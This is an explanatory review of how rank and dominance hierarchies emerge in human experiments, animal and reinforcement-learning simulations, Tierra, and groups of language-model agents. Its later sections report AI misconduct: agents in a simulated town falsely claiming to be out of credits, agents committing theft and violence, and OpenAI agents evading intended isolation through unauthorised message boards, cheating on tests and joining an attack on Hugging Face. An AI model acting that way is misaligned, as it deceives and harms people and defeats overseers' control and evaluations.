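Experiments can show how people acquire rank within an hour, with no role for reproduction. Przepiorka, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *How dominance hierarchies emerge from conflict*, had people play a conflict game in small groups. Players knew how ability was distributed in the group. The experimenters varied whether players knew their own ability and whether they could see what had happened in their partners' earlier encounters. Conflict revealed which players were more able, which reduced later conflict, much as the game-theory model had predicted.

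A simple case shows how a fight can carry such information. Suppose ability differs between players, the abler player always wins, and nobody knows who is able. A player has a 1 in 2 chance of beating a random opponent. The chance of beating two random opponents is 1 in 3, because each of the three players is equally likely to be the ablest. After one win, the chance of beating another random opponent is therefore (1/3)/(1/2), or 2 in 3. A winner has good reason to be bolder next time, even though it has become no stronger and no keener on rank. Exact copies have the same ability, so a win between them would be luck and would give the winner no such reason to be bolder.

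Other experiments have asked whether people defer to those they fear, to those they admire, or to both. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) had nearly 200 people work on a problem in small groups. In a second study, they tracked the eye movements of about 60 people watching recordings of the groups. Dominant and prestigious members both gained influence and attracted visual attention. According to Medical Xpress (2012), being likeable did not consistently bring status, and participants preferred prestigious leaders but were surprisingly likely to choose dominant ones.

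These groups were short-lived and had little at stake, so their members had less reason to unite against a bully than people who live together. Still, the result suggests a problem for operators who let agents choose their own coordinator. If models have learned from human writing to treat forcefulness as a sign of leadership, a domineering agent could be chosen even if it is not the most useful candidate. Experiments on the models themselves could test whether they have learned this.

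### Changes too fast for genes

Most human hierarchies are too recent, and changed too quickly, for genetic selection to explain them. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, but there is almost no sustained evidence of institutionalised inequality from before about 12,000 years ago. Smith, Smith and Codding suggest that the climate became more stable around then, which made rich patches of food reliable enough to be worth defending and passing on to descendants.

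*100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* finds that even after people began farming, marked inequality took a considerable time to appear. It compares early farmers with six communities in New Guinea. Where people left land fallow for more than 10 to 12 years, men gained prestige through hunting, ritual and war without becoming richer than others. Where people farmed more intensively, "Big-men" owned more pigs and shell wealth, but became prominent by giving it away. People pursued status differently in each setting, and nothing suggests that genetic differences explain this.

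East Polynesia provides a clearer comparison. Closely related people settled its islands about 800 years ago, probably descended from a society with only simple differences in rank. Hawaii became one of the most stratified societies in the region, while many atolls and less productive islands had only minor differences. For genetic selection to explain this pattern, it would have had to push dispositions in different directions on different islands, according to how productive each island was, within about 32 generations of 25 years. It is much more likely that people changed their rules and habits to suit what the land could support.

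Institutions also let families keep a high position without inheriting any special desire for it. In data from 21 pre-industrial societies, parents passed on material wealth more reliably than skills or social connections. In China, the Communist government tried to reverse the old economic hierarchy after 1949, but many families that had lost their wealth and status became elites again after the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli attribute this to lasting kinship ties, although the families may also have passed on skills or attitudes.

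Genetic selection may still have shaped the general human capacities for ambition, deference and resistance that all these institutions draw on. But the institutions changed too quickly for it to be the main reason one society has nobles and another does not. On the 100-slot cluster, 32 generations take only 32 nights, so a rapid change there could not be used to rule out selection.

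## Simulations: ranks among learning and evolving programs

Researchers can rarely separate learning from selection in human groups, but they can do so easily in simulations. They can let programs learn without copying any of them, or copy the more successful ones and record which inherited settings spread.

### Six learners and a game of Chicken

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied learning alone. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to repeat the ones that score well. Each of their six agents had its own neural network, a set of adjustable numbers that turned what the agent observed into a choice. In every round the software paired the agents at random. An agent saw only its opponent's identification number and then chose hawk or dove. The scores came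 from Chicken, a version of the hawk-dove game:

| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Agent plays dove | −2 | 0 |

The set-up, called Chicken Coop, gave agents no reward for rank, and all of them learned by the same standard method. Ranks formed anyway, because learning made small differences between agents grow. If a rival plays hawk with probability p, playing hawk brings 5 − 15p on average and playing dove brings −2p, so hawk is better when p is below 5/13, or about 38 percent. Suppose that by chance agent X plays hawk against Y 45 percent of the time, while Y plays hawk against X only 30 percent of the time. For X, hawk is worth 0.5 and dove −0.6, so X learns to play hawk more often. For Y, hawk is worth −1.75 and dove −0.9, so Y learns to yield. As Y yields more, X gains more from playing hawk, and as X plays hawk more, Y has more reason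 to yield.

Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if it played hawk at least about 55 percentage points more often when the two met. They trained 300 populations, which settled into 248 different hierarchies. Of these, 17 contained a circle of dominance, and the rest were straight orders. If coin tosses had settled every pair, only about 2 percent of groups of six would have formed a straight order.

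Luck does seem to have decided each agent's rank. Six agents can form 720 straight orders, and if 300 populations each picked one at random, we would expect about 245 different orders, very close to the actual number. Luck doesn't explain why the orders were straight, though. A likely reason is that each agent used a single network for all five opponents, so what it learned against one affected how it played against the rest, much like a winner or loser effect.

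The agent at the top of a linear hierarchy earned about 5 a round and the one at the bottom about −2. Yielding was still the bottom agent's best option, because resisting a committed hawk would have earned it −10. All the agents above it enforced the hierarchy this way, though none had a rule about punishment.

However, the scoring in Chicken Coop favours ranks unusually strongly. A pair in which one agent always yields earns 3 points a round between them, while two doves earn nothing. In the earlier hawk-dove game, with a slot worth 6, two doves earned as much between them as a ranked pair. Taking turns in Chicken Coop would also have earned 3 points, but agents that saw only a number could not track whose turn it was. The experiment therefore leaves open whether learners would form ranks if sharing peacefully earned them just as much.

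The comparison with animals is suggestive at best. Hens in 14 groups of four tended to keep their positions, high or low, as agents did in Chicken Coop. In 20 groups of 12 male mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of circles, and populations of 12 agents showed the same pattern. But Rachum and colleagues chose the learning speed in the mouse comparison to match the mice as closely as possible. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

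### A rank attached to a number

Rachum and colleagues tested whether ranks depended on recognition by replacing the opponent's number with a random one in some rounds. They tried eleven frequencies, from never to always, with ten populations at each. The more often agents saw random numbers, the weaker their dominance relationships became. This supports the theoretical argument that copies with no distinguishing marks would have trouble forming lasting ranks.

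A hierarchy could also persist after most of its members were replaced. In another experiment, the researchers put trained agents from an established population among untrained newcomers, who took over the agent numbers of the missing members. Two experienced agents were enough for the four newcomers to learn much of the old order among themselves. In a median of 80 percent of newcomer pairs, the same agent number was on top as before, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

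Two agents could pass on an order that mostly concerned others. Suppose the old order was A, B, C, D, E, F, and only B and E remain. Both yield to the newcomer with A's number and play hawk against the one with F's. The newcomers with C's and D's numbers lose to B and win against E. If winning makes a newcomer bolder towards everyone, the new A will come to dominate the new C and D, and they will dominate the new F. Only the order of C and D is left to chance. Averaged over all the pairs of agents that might remain, this mechanism would settle half the newcomers' relationships correctly and leave the other half to chance, for a fidelity of 75 percent, which is close to what Rachum and colleagues found.

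An operator could accidentally produce the same effect by reusing a deleted agent's identification number for a new agent. Other agents may then defer to the new agent from the first day because of what they learned about its predecessor.

Selection cannot explain any of these hierarchies, because no agent in Chicken Coop left copies. The near-random orders also give no sign that the top agents started with a stronger tendency to dominate. But learning changed their networks, so copying a top-ranked agent would copy its habits. If an operator filled all six places with copies of the agent that had dominated everyone, each copy would have learned to play hawk against five of the six numbers, so most meetings would begin as damaging fights. The original agent's success depended on five others that had learned to yield, and their habits, stored in their own networks, would not be copied.

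Chicken Coop also leaves out two abilities that agents on a real cluster might have. One is anticipating how others will learn. Rachum and colleagues suggest that such an agent might teach others to rank it higher, which would be much closer to status-seeking. Bouteiller (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 agents learning at once and found that learners of this kind delayed cooperative outcomes in the hawk-dove game. Agents in those simulations could not base their choices on whom they met, so the results can't show whether such learners would climb a hierarchy.

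Agents in Chicken Coop also cannot choose whom to meet, so random pairing sends them back to the same bully again and again. In *Avoiding the bullies*, agents play a conflict game that gives the higher-ranking player an advantage, and they learn which partners to visit as well as how to treat them. An agent can deprive a bully of a partner by learning to visit someone else.

Ranks can form even when programs have no score to improve. Charlotte Hemelrijk's DomWorld, a simulation built to study primate groups, gives agents fixed rules for when to attack and when to flee. They move around an unlimited space, approach one another when far apart, and may fight when close. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* describes how each agent's dominance value determines its chance of winning. Winning raises this value and losing lowers it,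 by more when the result is unexpected. The hierarchies resemble those of real animals in several respects, but the programmer supplied both the aggression and the winner and loser effects. DomWorld can therefore show that certain rules are enough to produce ranks, but not whether selection would favour those rules.

### When the way of learning evolves

Olof Leimar studied that question in 2021 in *The American Naturalist*. His simulated animals learned whom to fight and whom to avoid, as the agents in Chicken Coop did, but they also inherited settings that controlled their learning. Animals with more successful settings left more offspring. Every step up the hierarchy brought the same gain in reproduction. According to Leimar and Bshary, who later extended the model, very strong winner and loser effects made hierarchies form more slowly, especially in larger groups, and in extreme cases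 prevented them from forming.

Animals in these models learn from a perceived reward, an internal signal that guides behaviour but does not itself count towards reproduction. Acting aggressively brings a perceived reward v, which is an inherited setting. A round of fighting also brings a penalty, which averages about 1 between equals. If one animal is stronger by a typical amount (0.5 on the model's scale), the penalty is about 0.61 for the stronger animal and 1.65 for the weaker. With v at 0.95, the stronger animal perceives a net reward of 0.34 and the weaker a net loss of 0.70. The stronger animal therefore learns to act aggressively and the weaker learns to submit, even though both inherited the same v.

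Most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, and the stronger animal usually ranked higher. The correlation between rank and fighting ability was between 0.85 and 0.89 in most versions of the model. It fell to between 0.75 and 0.80 when only the top rank brought extra reproduction, since the order among lower ranks then mattered less. Middle-ranking animals generally fought the most, and the lowest-ranking often suffered the most damage.

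The amount of fighting also depended on the kind of damage it did. Fighting normally weakened an animal immediately and slightly raised its risk of death. When Leimar and Bshary removed the weakening, there was more fighting overall, even though they had made the risk of death per unit of damage five times as high. For an agent, the weakening might correspond to losing some of its budget in every dispute, and the risk of death to a small added chance of deletion at the end of the day.

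Leimar and Bshary's model assigned each animal's fighting ability at random at the start of its life, and animals did not pass on what they learned. High rank therefore could not run in families. The animals instead evolved a way of learning that could make them dominant or submissive. Unlike these animals, an AI agent copied with its memory would also pass on what it had learned.

The assumption that all individuals are alike may be fairly accurate for copied agents, although Leimar and McNamara warn that it makes models of animals miss many real processes. Kura and colleagues describe a model by van Doorn and co-workers in which all individuals have the same ability, and earlier wins and losses affect only what they choose to do. Evolution in this model could produce the familiar convention that past winners are aggressive and past losers hold back, or the reverse, in which the loser of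 an aggressive interaction takes the higher position. A past win can therefore work as an arbitrary signal, like arriving first, and selection among identical copies could favour following the signal without favouring any wish to win.

### Gaining by holding others back

In *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) also let interference evolve, a trait that measured how strongly an animal acted to reduce the reproduction of those ranked below it. Interfering used up some of the animal's own resources. The benefit depended on whether competition was local, with each group producing a fixed number of offspring, or global, with more productive groups producing more.

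Suppose eight agents on a team each produce 10 units of work. The top agent then gives up 1 unit of its own output to obstruct the other seven, cutting each of them to 5, so it now produces 9 of the team's 44 units. If the operator always makes eight copies from each team and allocates them in proportion to output, obstruction raises the agent's expected number of copies from 1 to 1.64. If the operator instead allocates copies in proportion to output across a large population that still averages 10 units, obstruction lowers that number to 0.9.

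In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, interference evolved to a strength of 6.76 when competition was entirely local, 0.80 when it was half local, and 0.02 when it was entirely global. At a strength of 6.76, dominant animals almost eliminated the contested reproduction of those below them. The animals were unrelated, so the result does not depend on any benefit to kin. When Leimar and Bshary made interference much more harmful to the animal doing it and less effective, it evolved to nearly zero even under local competition.

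The perceived reward for aggression, v, evolved to 0.95 under local competition and 0.82 under global competition. When damage from fighting also made animals worse parents, v evolved to 0.94 under local competition but only 0.57 under global competition. Fighting was about ten times as common under local competition without the parenting penalty as under global competition with it. Selection can therefore strengthen an inherited attraction to aggression, and the rule for dividing up reproduction affects how much.

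The trait v differs from a wish for status because it makes aggressive acts rewarding whether or not they improve an animal's rank. Eight other learning traits were evolving at the same time, so v alone does not determine how aggressive an animal becomes. Still, an operator who gave each team a fixed quota of copies might favour agents that obstruct their team-mates, even if they meant to reward only output.

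In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, low-ranking animals could also reproduce without a contest. Raising the chance from 10 to 50 percent that an offspring came from uncontested reproduction made fights shorter and less damaging, but hardly changed interference. A guaranteed minimum of computing time might therefore leave high-ranking agents with the same reason to hold others back, even if it reduced open disputes.

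### The advantage of refusing to learn

An individual that does not adapt can also outscore the learners around it. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a group of five. In each round, everyone picks one of two actions and scores a point for each other member who picked the opposite one. If all five choose at random, they average 2 points. If one member always picks the second action while the other four learn, the learners adjust until both actions bring them the same score, which happens when they pick the second action a third of the time. The member that never adapts then averages 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67 points, while the learners still average 2.

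The same reasoning applies to the dispute over a slot, with V = 6 and C = 10. Suppose one of five agents always plays hawk, and the other four learn but cannot tell their opponents apart. The learners come to play hawk about 47 percent of the time and earn 1.2 per meeting, while the stubborn hawk earns 2.27. If the learners could recognise the stubborn hawk, they would do better to yield to it every time, and it would earn 6 per meeting instead of 2.27. It would keep this advantage at least until a second stubborn hawk arrived, since the two would average −2 whenever they met.

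When McNamara and colleagues let inherited biases in learning evolve, an advantage of this kind sometimes split the population into distinct types. In their game, some individuals search for food and others take a share of what they find. After 50,000 generations of asexual reproduction, one version of the game had three types: one biased towards searching, one biased towards taking, and one that learned readily from experience. Another version had two types. With sexual reproduction, the population remained a single type with some variation around the average. Copying an agent is a form of asexual reproduction, so distinct types may be more likely among agents than among most animals.

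The hawk-dove game, the one most like a dispute over a slot, produced only a very weak tendency to split. The tendency was stronger when fighting ability could also evolve and poor fighters had some advantage outside the contest. A distinct group of very poor fighters then appeared and quickly learned not to play hawk, so selection among learners can evidently favour specialists in yielding. The equivalent on a cluster would be a lineage that put almost no resources into disputes and used what it saved for paid work.

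Stubbornness is less of an advantage in larger groups, because one individual has less influence on what the others learn. An agent in a permanent team of five could train its team-mates to give way, but it would have little chance of doing so in a cluster of thousands of agents that it met at random.

### Programs that competed for a computer

All these models represent competition by awarding points or offspring. In Tierra, a system created by the biologist Thomas Ray, programs competed directly for the computer's processor time and memory. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their material. The programs occupied a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, according to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992).

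Ray started Tierra with a single program that could only copy itself. Random changes to bits in memory created variants. Each program got a fixed ration of processor time, and when the memory filled up, a function called the reaper deleted old or defective programs. Tierra therefore met all of Lewontin's conditions for selection, and both processor time and memory were scarce.

Programs that copied themselves faster left more offspring. A shorter program has less to copy, so one with 40 instructions can reproduce about twice as often as one with 80, all else being equal. Shorter programs did evolve. This was largely scramble competition, since a program gained by needing less time, not by making its rivals wait.

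Some programs then became shorter by losing a vital part of their copying code. These parasites reproduced by running their neighbours' code. Some hosts evolved immunity, and others became hyper-parasites, which took parasites' processor time by making the parasites copy them. Ray's 1991 paper, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, also reports sociality and cheating. In one run, more than 29,000 kinds of program descended from a single ancestor.

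None of those interactions is a hierarchy. A hyper-parasite takes processor time from a parasite, but the parasite does not learn to give way the next time they interact. This works because of how the two programs are written, and it would work as well between programs that had never interacted before. Selection for computing power thus produced efficiency, exploitation and defences against exploitation, but no ranks.

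This is good evidence that scarcity, heritable variation and selection are not enough to create a hierarchy, but weaker evidence about language model agents. A program of a few dozen instructions has little capacity to recognise a particular rival or remember who won, whereas an agent with a memory file can do both. Parasitism may carry over more easily. An agent that reused other agents' finished work and did none of its own could earn its slot with little effort and leave many copies without needing any rank.

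The simulations differ in what agents could fight over and in what passed from one generation to the next:

| Simulation | What was scarce | Could individuals contest it? | What varied | What offspring or copies inherited | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken Coop | The higher score in each meeting | Yes, by playing hawk | Learned habits, starting from luck | Nothing, as there was no copying; newcomers learned the order from experienced agents | Mostly straight hierarchies, with luck deciding who ranked where |
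| DomWorld | No resource; nearness set off fights | No resource to contest | Dominance values, which rose and fell with results | Nothing, as there was no reproduction | Ranks that followed from programmed rules |
| Leimar and Bshary | Reproduction | Yes, by fighting and interference | Fighting ability, learning traits, strength of interference | Learning traits and interference, but not ability or rank | Hierarchies, with strong interference only under local competition |
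| McNamara and colleagues | Food or another contested resource | Yes, in the hawk-dove game | Biases in learning; in some runs, ability | The biases and the ability | Distinct types in the food-sharing game, but only a weak tendency to split in hawk-dove |
| Tierra | Processor time and memory | Barely, though programs could exploit one another | Program code | Program code | Shorter programs, parasites and defences, but no reported hierarchy |

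## Groups of language model agents: rank and deference without selection

The programs in those simulations started with no information about rank, whereas language models learn from human writing, which contains many descriptions of bosses, experts, trainees and rivals. Agents built on these models may therefore tend to treat one another according to rank even before anyone copies the successful agents. Selection could then make this tendency more or less common without having to create it.

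### Deference to a label

In a 1972 study by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, Air Force personnel of equal rank judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, learned a partner's answer, and could then change their own. They deferred to the partner more often if they believed the partner outranked them, although military rank has nothing to do with judging patterns. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted the experiment for pairs of language models.

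Each model rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. It then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Each of the six conditions had about 500 pairs. Every pair was new, so no model could remember an earlier win or loss. The models deferred in these percentages of trials:

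| First model | Second model | Labels | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
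| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Two identical models formed a clear hierarchy when given different labels. The one labelled "junior trainee" deferred in 59 percent of trials, and the one labelled "senior expert and team leader" deferred in 24 percent.

The gap between the two models depended heavily on the wording of the labels. In a pilot study, Barkett described only credentials, such as degrees and years of experience, and the gap was 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). It grew to 35 points when the prompts named a leader and a trainee and stated whose judgement took precedence. A prompt like that is close to an instruction, and companies train these models to follow instructions.

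When the two models differed, swapping the labels did not reverse the hierarchy. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, deferred in about three quarters of trials even when its prompt labelled it senior. Barkett concludes that a difference in capability overrides the labels. But with equal labels the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, so capability alone did not produce a hierarchy either. In these pairs, only the stronger model's senior label made much difference, cutting its deference from 76 to 37 percent.

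The mixed pairs may also have deferred more simply because their first ratings differed more often. A model can defer only if the two first ratings differ, and two copies of one model will often give the same rating. Suppose copies gave the same first rating in 45 percent of trials and different models never did. A model that moved towards its partner in 77 percent of disagreements would then have a deference rate of 42 percent with a copy and 77 percent with a different model. Those figures are close to Barkett's, and they could arise without either model judging which was more capable.

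The experiment measured deference to a rank that Barkett assigned. The models could do nothing to gain the senior label, so the results can't show whether either of them would have tried. A test of status-seeking would have to require a model to give up something for the label, for example part of its budget for a title that did not help with the task. Both models were also small or old, and the newer one dated from April 2025.

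The result still matters for copying because every copy of an agent would keep the label in its prompt. But as with the top agent in Chicken Coop, copying a successful "team leader" would not copy the trainees that had yielded to it.

### Competing for limited capacity

Barkett's models had nothing to compete for, but the seven agents tested in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, March 2026) shared a resource with room for between one and six of them. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If there was room for all that tried, they each gained a point and those that held back each lost one. If too many tried, they each lost a point and those that held back each gained one.

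The agents ran on very small language models from three families, with 124 to 410 million adjustable numbers each. A model saw only how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and predicted the next number. If it gave a probability m that there would be room, its agent tried with probability

pm + (1 − p)(1 − m).

Here p is the agent's tendency to follow its model's prediction. With m at 0.8, an agent with a p of 1 tries 80 percent of the time, while one with a p of 0 does the opposite of the prediction and tries 20 percent of the time. Learning changed only p, not the language models.

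Johnson varied the mix of models, whether agents learned, whether they formed groups and how many agents the resource had room for. Diverse models and learning made overload more common when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but brought it close to zero when there was room for clearly more than half.

Groups had the opposite effect, making overload less common when capacity was scarce and slightly more common when it was plentiful. In runs with 15 agents, grouping cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40 percent of them and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67 percent. In runs with seven agents, the agents usually split within about 50 rounds into three that followed their models' predictions, three that went against them, and one on its own, which limited how many could rush in together. If every member of a group acts alike, the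 group adds to the variation in demand in proportion to the square of its size, so groups of three, three and one add 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 units, compared with 49 for a single group of seven.

The simplest agents did best under scarcity, but the comparison favoured them. They were identical, and each tried at random with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With room for two of seven, for example, each tried two sevenths of the time. Johnson had in effect given them the right probability, which an operator could do only by knowing the capacity in advance.

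The groups depended on a rule in the surrounding software that moved agents towards others with a similar p, although Johnson describes them as forming spontaneously. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

The groups were not ranks either. When the resource had room for only one agent, the agents that followed their models' predictions won 84 percent of rounds, although the resource was overloaded 92 percent of the time. Only agents that held back gained a point in an overloaded round, so the followers must have won about three quarters of all rounds by staying away from the resource. Johnson likens this to the dominant tribe in *Lord of the Flies*, but no agent could keep another out, so this was scramble competition.

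Larger models may not coordinate better. Johnson reports that when Mori and colleagues put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game, the more capable models did worse.

### Towns that ran on compute credits

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Each agent's energy fell steadily, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. Agents recharged by spending compute credits, and each started with three. They could earn more by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also give credits away or steal them, though the towns' rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception.

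Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table gives inequality in credits as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Share of actions that were violence, theft or arson | Gini coefficient | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.48 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
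| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 0.51 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | No survivors | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | No survivors | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 0.59 | 12 |

The Grok town died out within four days, after 183 crimes (according to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*). Crime alone does not explain which towns survived. The Gemini town had a higher crime rate and lost nobody. The GPT-5-mini agents all died despite committing few crimes. They hardly coordinated and never voted on a town proposal.

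Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest of the models, which fits its record on crime. But the Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions. In nearly all of them, an agent falsely told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. These agents got resources by pretending to be worse off than they were, so an observer who looked only for boasts and threats would have missed the deception.

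The towns are poor evidence that models seek status unprompted, because the prompts partly told them to. Every agent had a need called Influence, which ran down over time. The prompt suggested restoring it by winning votes, writing good blog posts, or acting to "assert social dominance through physical interactions". These interactions ranged from hugs to punches, although the prompt added that violence was a crime. It also showed each resident's wealth bracket, a visible mark of rank. Some agents also had combative roles. One agent was to use its resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals, and another was to create conflict.

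Still, all the towns used the same prompts, and the Claude agents committed no crimes, while about one in 19 of the Gemini agents' actions was a crime. The models evidently had very different tendencies. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The third, whose role was to create conflict, committed only three, so neither the model nor the role alone explains the pattern.

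Neighbours may also affect how agents behave. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, holding three of the ten roles, so their roles could explain part of the difference. If neighbours do have this effect, testing a lineage only among its own copies could underestimate or overestimate how well it would behave on a shared cluster.

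The inequality figures are also hard to compare, because the mixed town's figure covers only its three survivors. By the usual formula, the Gini coefficient for three agents cannot exceed 0.67, so the mixed town's 0.59 means that one survivor held nearly all the credits. The maximum for ten agents is 0.9, and the Claude town's 0.48 is much further below it. Unequal credits also do not amount to a hierarchy, since it may be that no other agent defers to a rich one.

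Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the broad outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They used the companies' cheaper models and caution against ranking the models on these results. No town copied its successful members. Agents could vote to create new ones, and the mixed town approved one proposal to do so, but the new agent never appeared.

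### A message board among duplicates

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents organised themselves without anyone planning it. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity tests and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and cooperated to cheat on the tests, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes how the agents divided the work.

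One agent started a message board with a request for help on a task that turned out to be impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had joined, and in under a week the agents posted over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents teamed up with duplicates that had the same task, forming what METR calls "exact task teams". Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together on larger projects, because many of them faced the same obstacle and one solution would have served them all.

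About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and became a major coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed part of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming ownership of shared tools, pausing work and vetoing actions. These conventions did not always work, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

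The pseudonymous blogger Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, calls the result a "Big Man polity", after New Guinea's Big-men, who hold no formal office and depend on willing followers. The comparison partly fits, because nobody appointed the coordinator and METR describes no force or threat behind its assignments. The coordinator's rank therefore looks more like prestige than dominance.

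But METR's figures do not fit a group under one leader. The coordinator sent about 20 percent of all assignments on 9 July, and only about 5 percent by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators took on more. One of these rose quickly after a technical success. Results could evidently also redirect the group without an order from the original coordinator, since hundreds of agents dropped their projects to join the attack once one agent had made a discovery and another had reproduced it.

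Policy Tensor also asks how a leader could emerge among practically identical agents. The coordinator and the founder had the same task, but the coordinator had a larger budget and the founder passed its work on to it, reports Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation and summarised it under the same title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An agent that can run for longer and starts with a file of others' findings is a natural choice to organise a project. Similarly, the copy with the largest budget on a cluster might end up in charge even if all the copies had the same weights and prompt.

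There is also little sign that the coordinator wanted rank for its own sake. In the reasoning METR quotes, it worried about duplicated effort and concluded that it should delegate and "not own everything". It also believed it had disqualified itself from passing its test, and many of the tasks it assigned were to find a way around that. Leading the others was useful for its own task, so this was not status-seeking.

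Some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could make them fail their tasks. Recruiters sometimes argued forcefully that an agent that could no longer score had nothing to lose and could help hundreds of others. Grafen's desperado effect predicts that individuals with nothing to lose will fight. But these agents were not competing for slots, and one agent's success did not make another's less likely, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how duplicates would behave on the 100-slot cluster.

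Policy Tensor points out that the agents did not reproduce, so selection among them cannot explain how they organised. That is right for the week in question, but training could have prepared them to organise. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and a researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. The board also outlasted many of its users. Policy Tensor reports that a later group found it and adopted its methods of communication, so the group inherited these methods through a shared record instead of through copied files.

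METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts and warns that these readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. Its estimates of the coordinator's share of assignments are also uncertain, but one agent could have run the whole group only if those estimates were far too low.

### Unequal attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, provides larger-scale data on reputation. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the site's first 12 days. Upvotes were distributed far more unequally than posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992, compared with 0.601 for posts per account.

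Other measures also show strong inequality, though not always as much. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.935 for karma, the site's reputation score, and describes this as higher than on even the most unequal human platforms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 0.839 for activity, which measures how much agents post rather than how others regard them. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

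Upvotes can be very unequally distributed without any agent leading for long. Suppose 1,000 agents use a site for ten days, and each day a different one gets 100 upvotes while the rest get none. At the end, ten agents hold all the upvotes and the Gini coefficient is 0.99, but no agent has led for more than a day. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for lasting leaders on Moltbook by measuring each day which agents received comments and replies from other influential agents. Influence was concentrated at first but soon spread out as the site grew, and no stable core formed, so Moltbook showed little sign of a hierarchy despite its great inequality.

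Early arrivals collected more upvotes. This might mean that already popular agents attract more upvotes, or only that early arrivals had more time to collect them, which the comparison did not correct for. Price and colleagues also found that only about 1 percent of commenting relationships ran in both directions. That figure is probably too low, because their data from the site included only direct comments on posts, so an author's reply to a commenter did not count.

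Why some agents gained more followers than others is less clear. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that the number of followers correlated more strongly with karma (0.43) than with the number of posts (0.25), and concluded that agents reward usefulness over volume. Karma alone accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in followers, and the number of posts alone for about 6 percent. Karma also comes from other users' votes, so an agent that attracts attention for any reason could gain both karma and followers. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether agents gained followers through skill or self-promotion.

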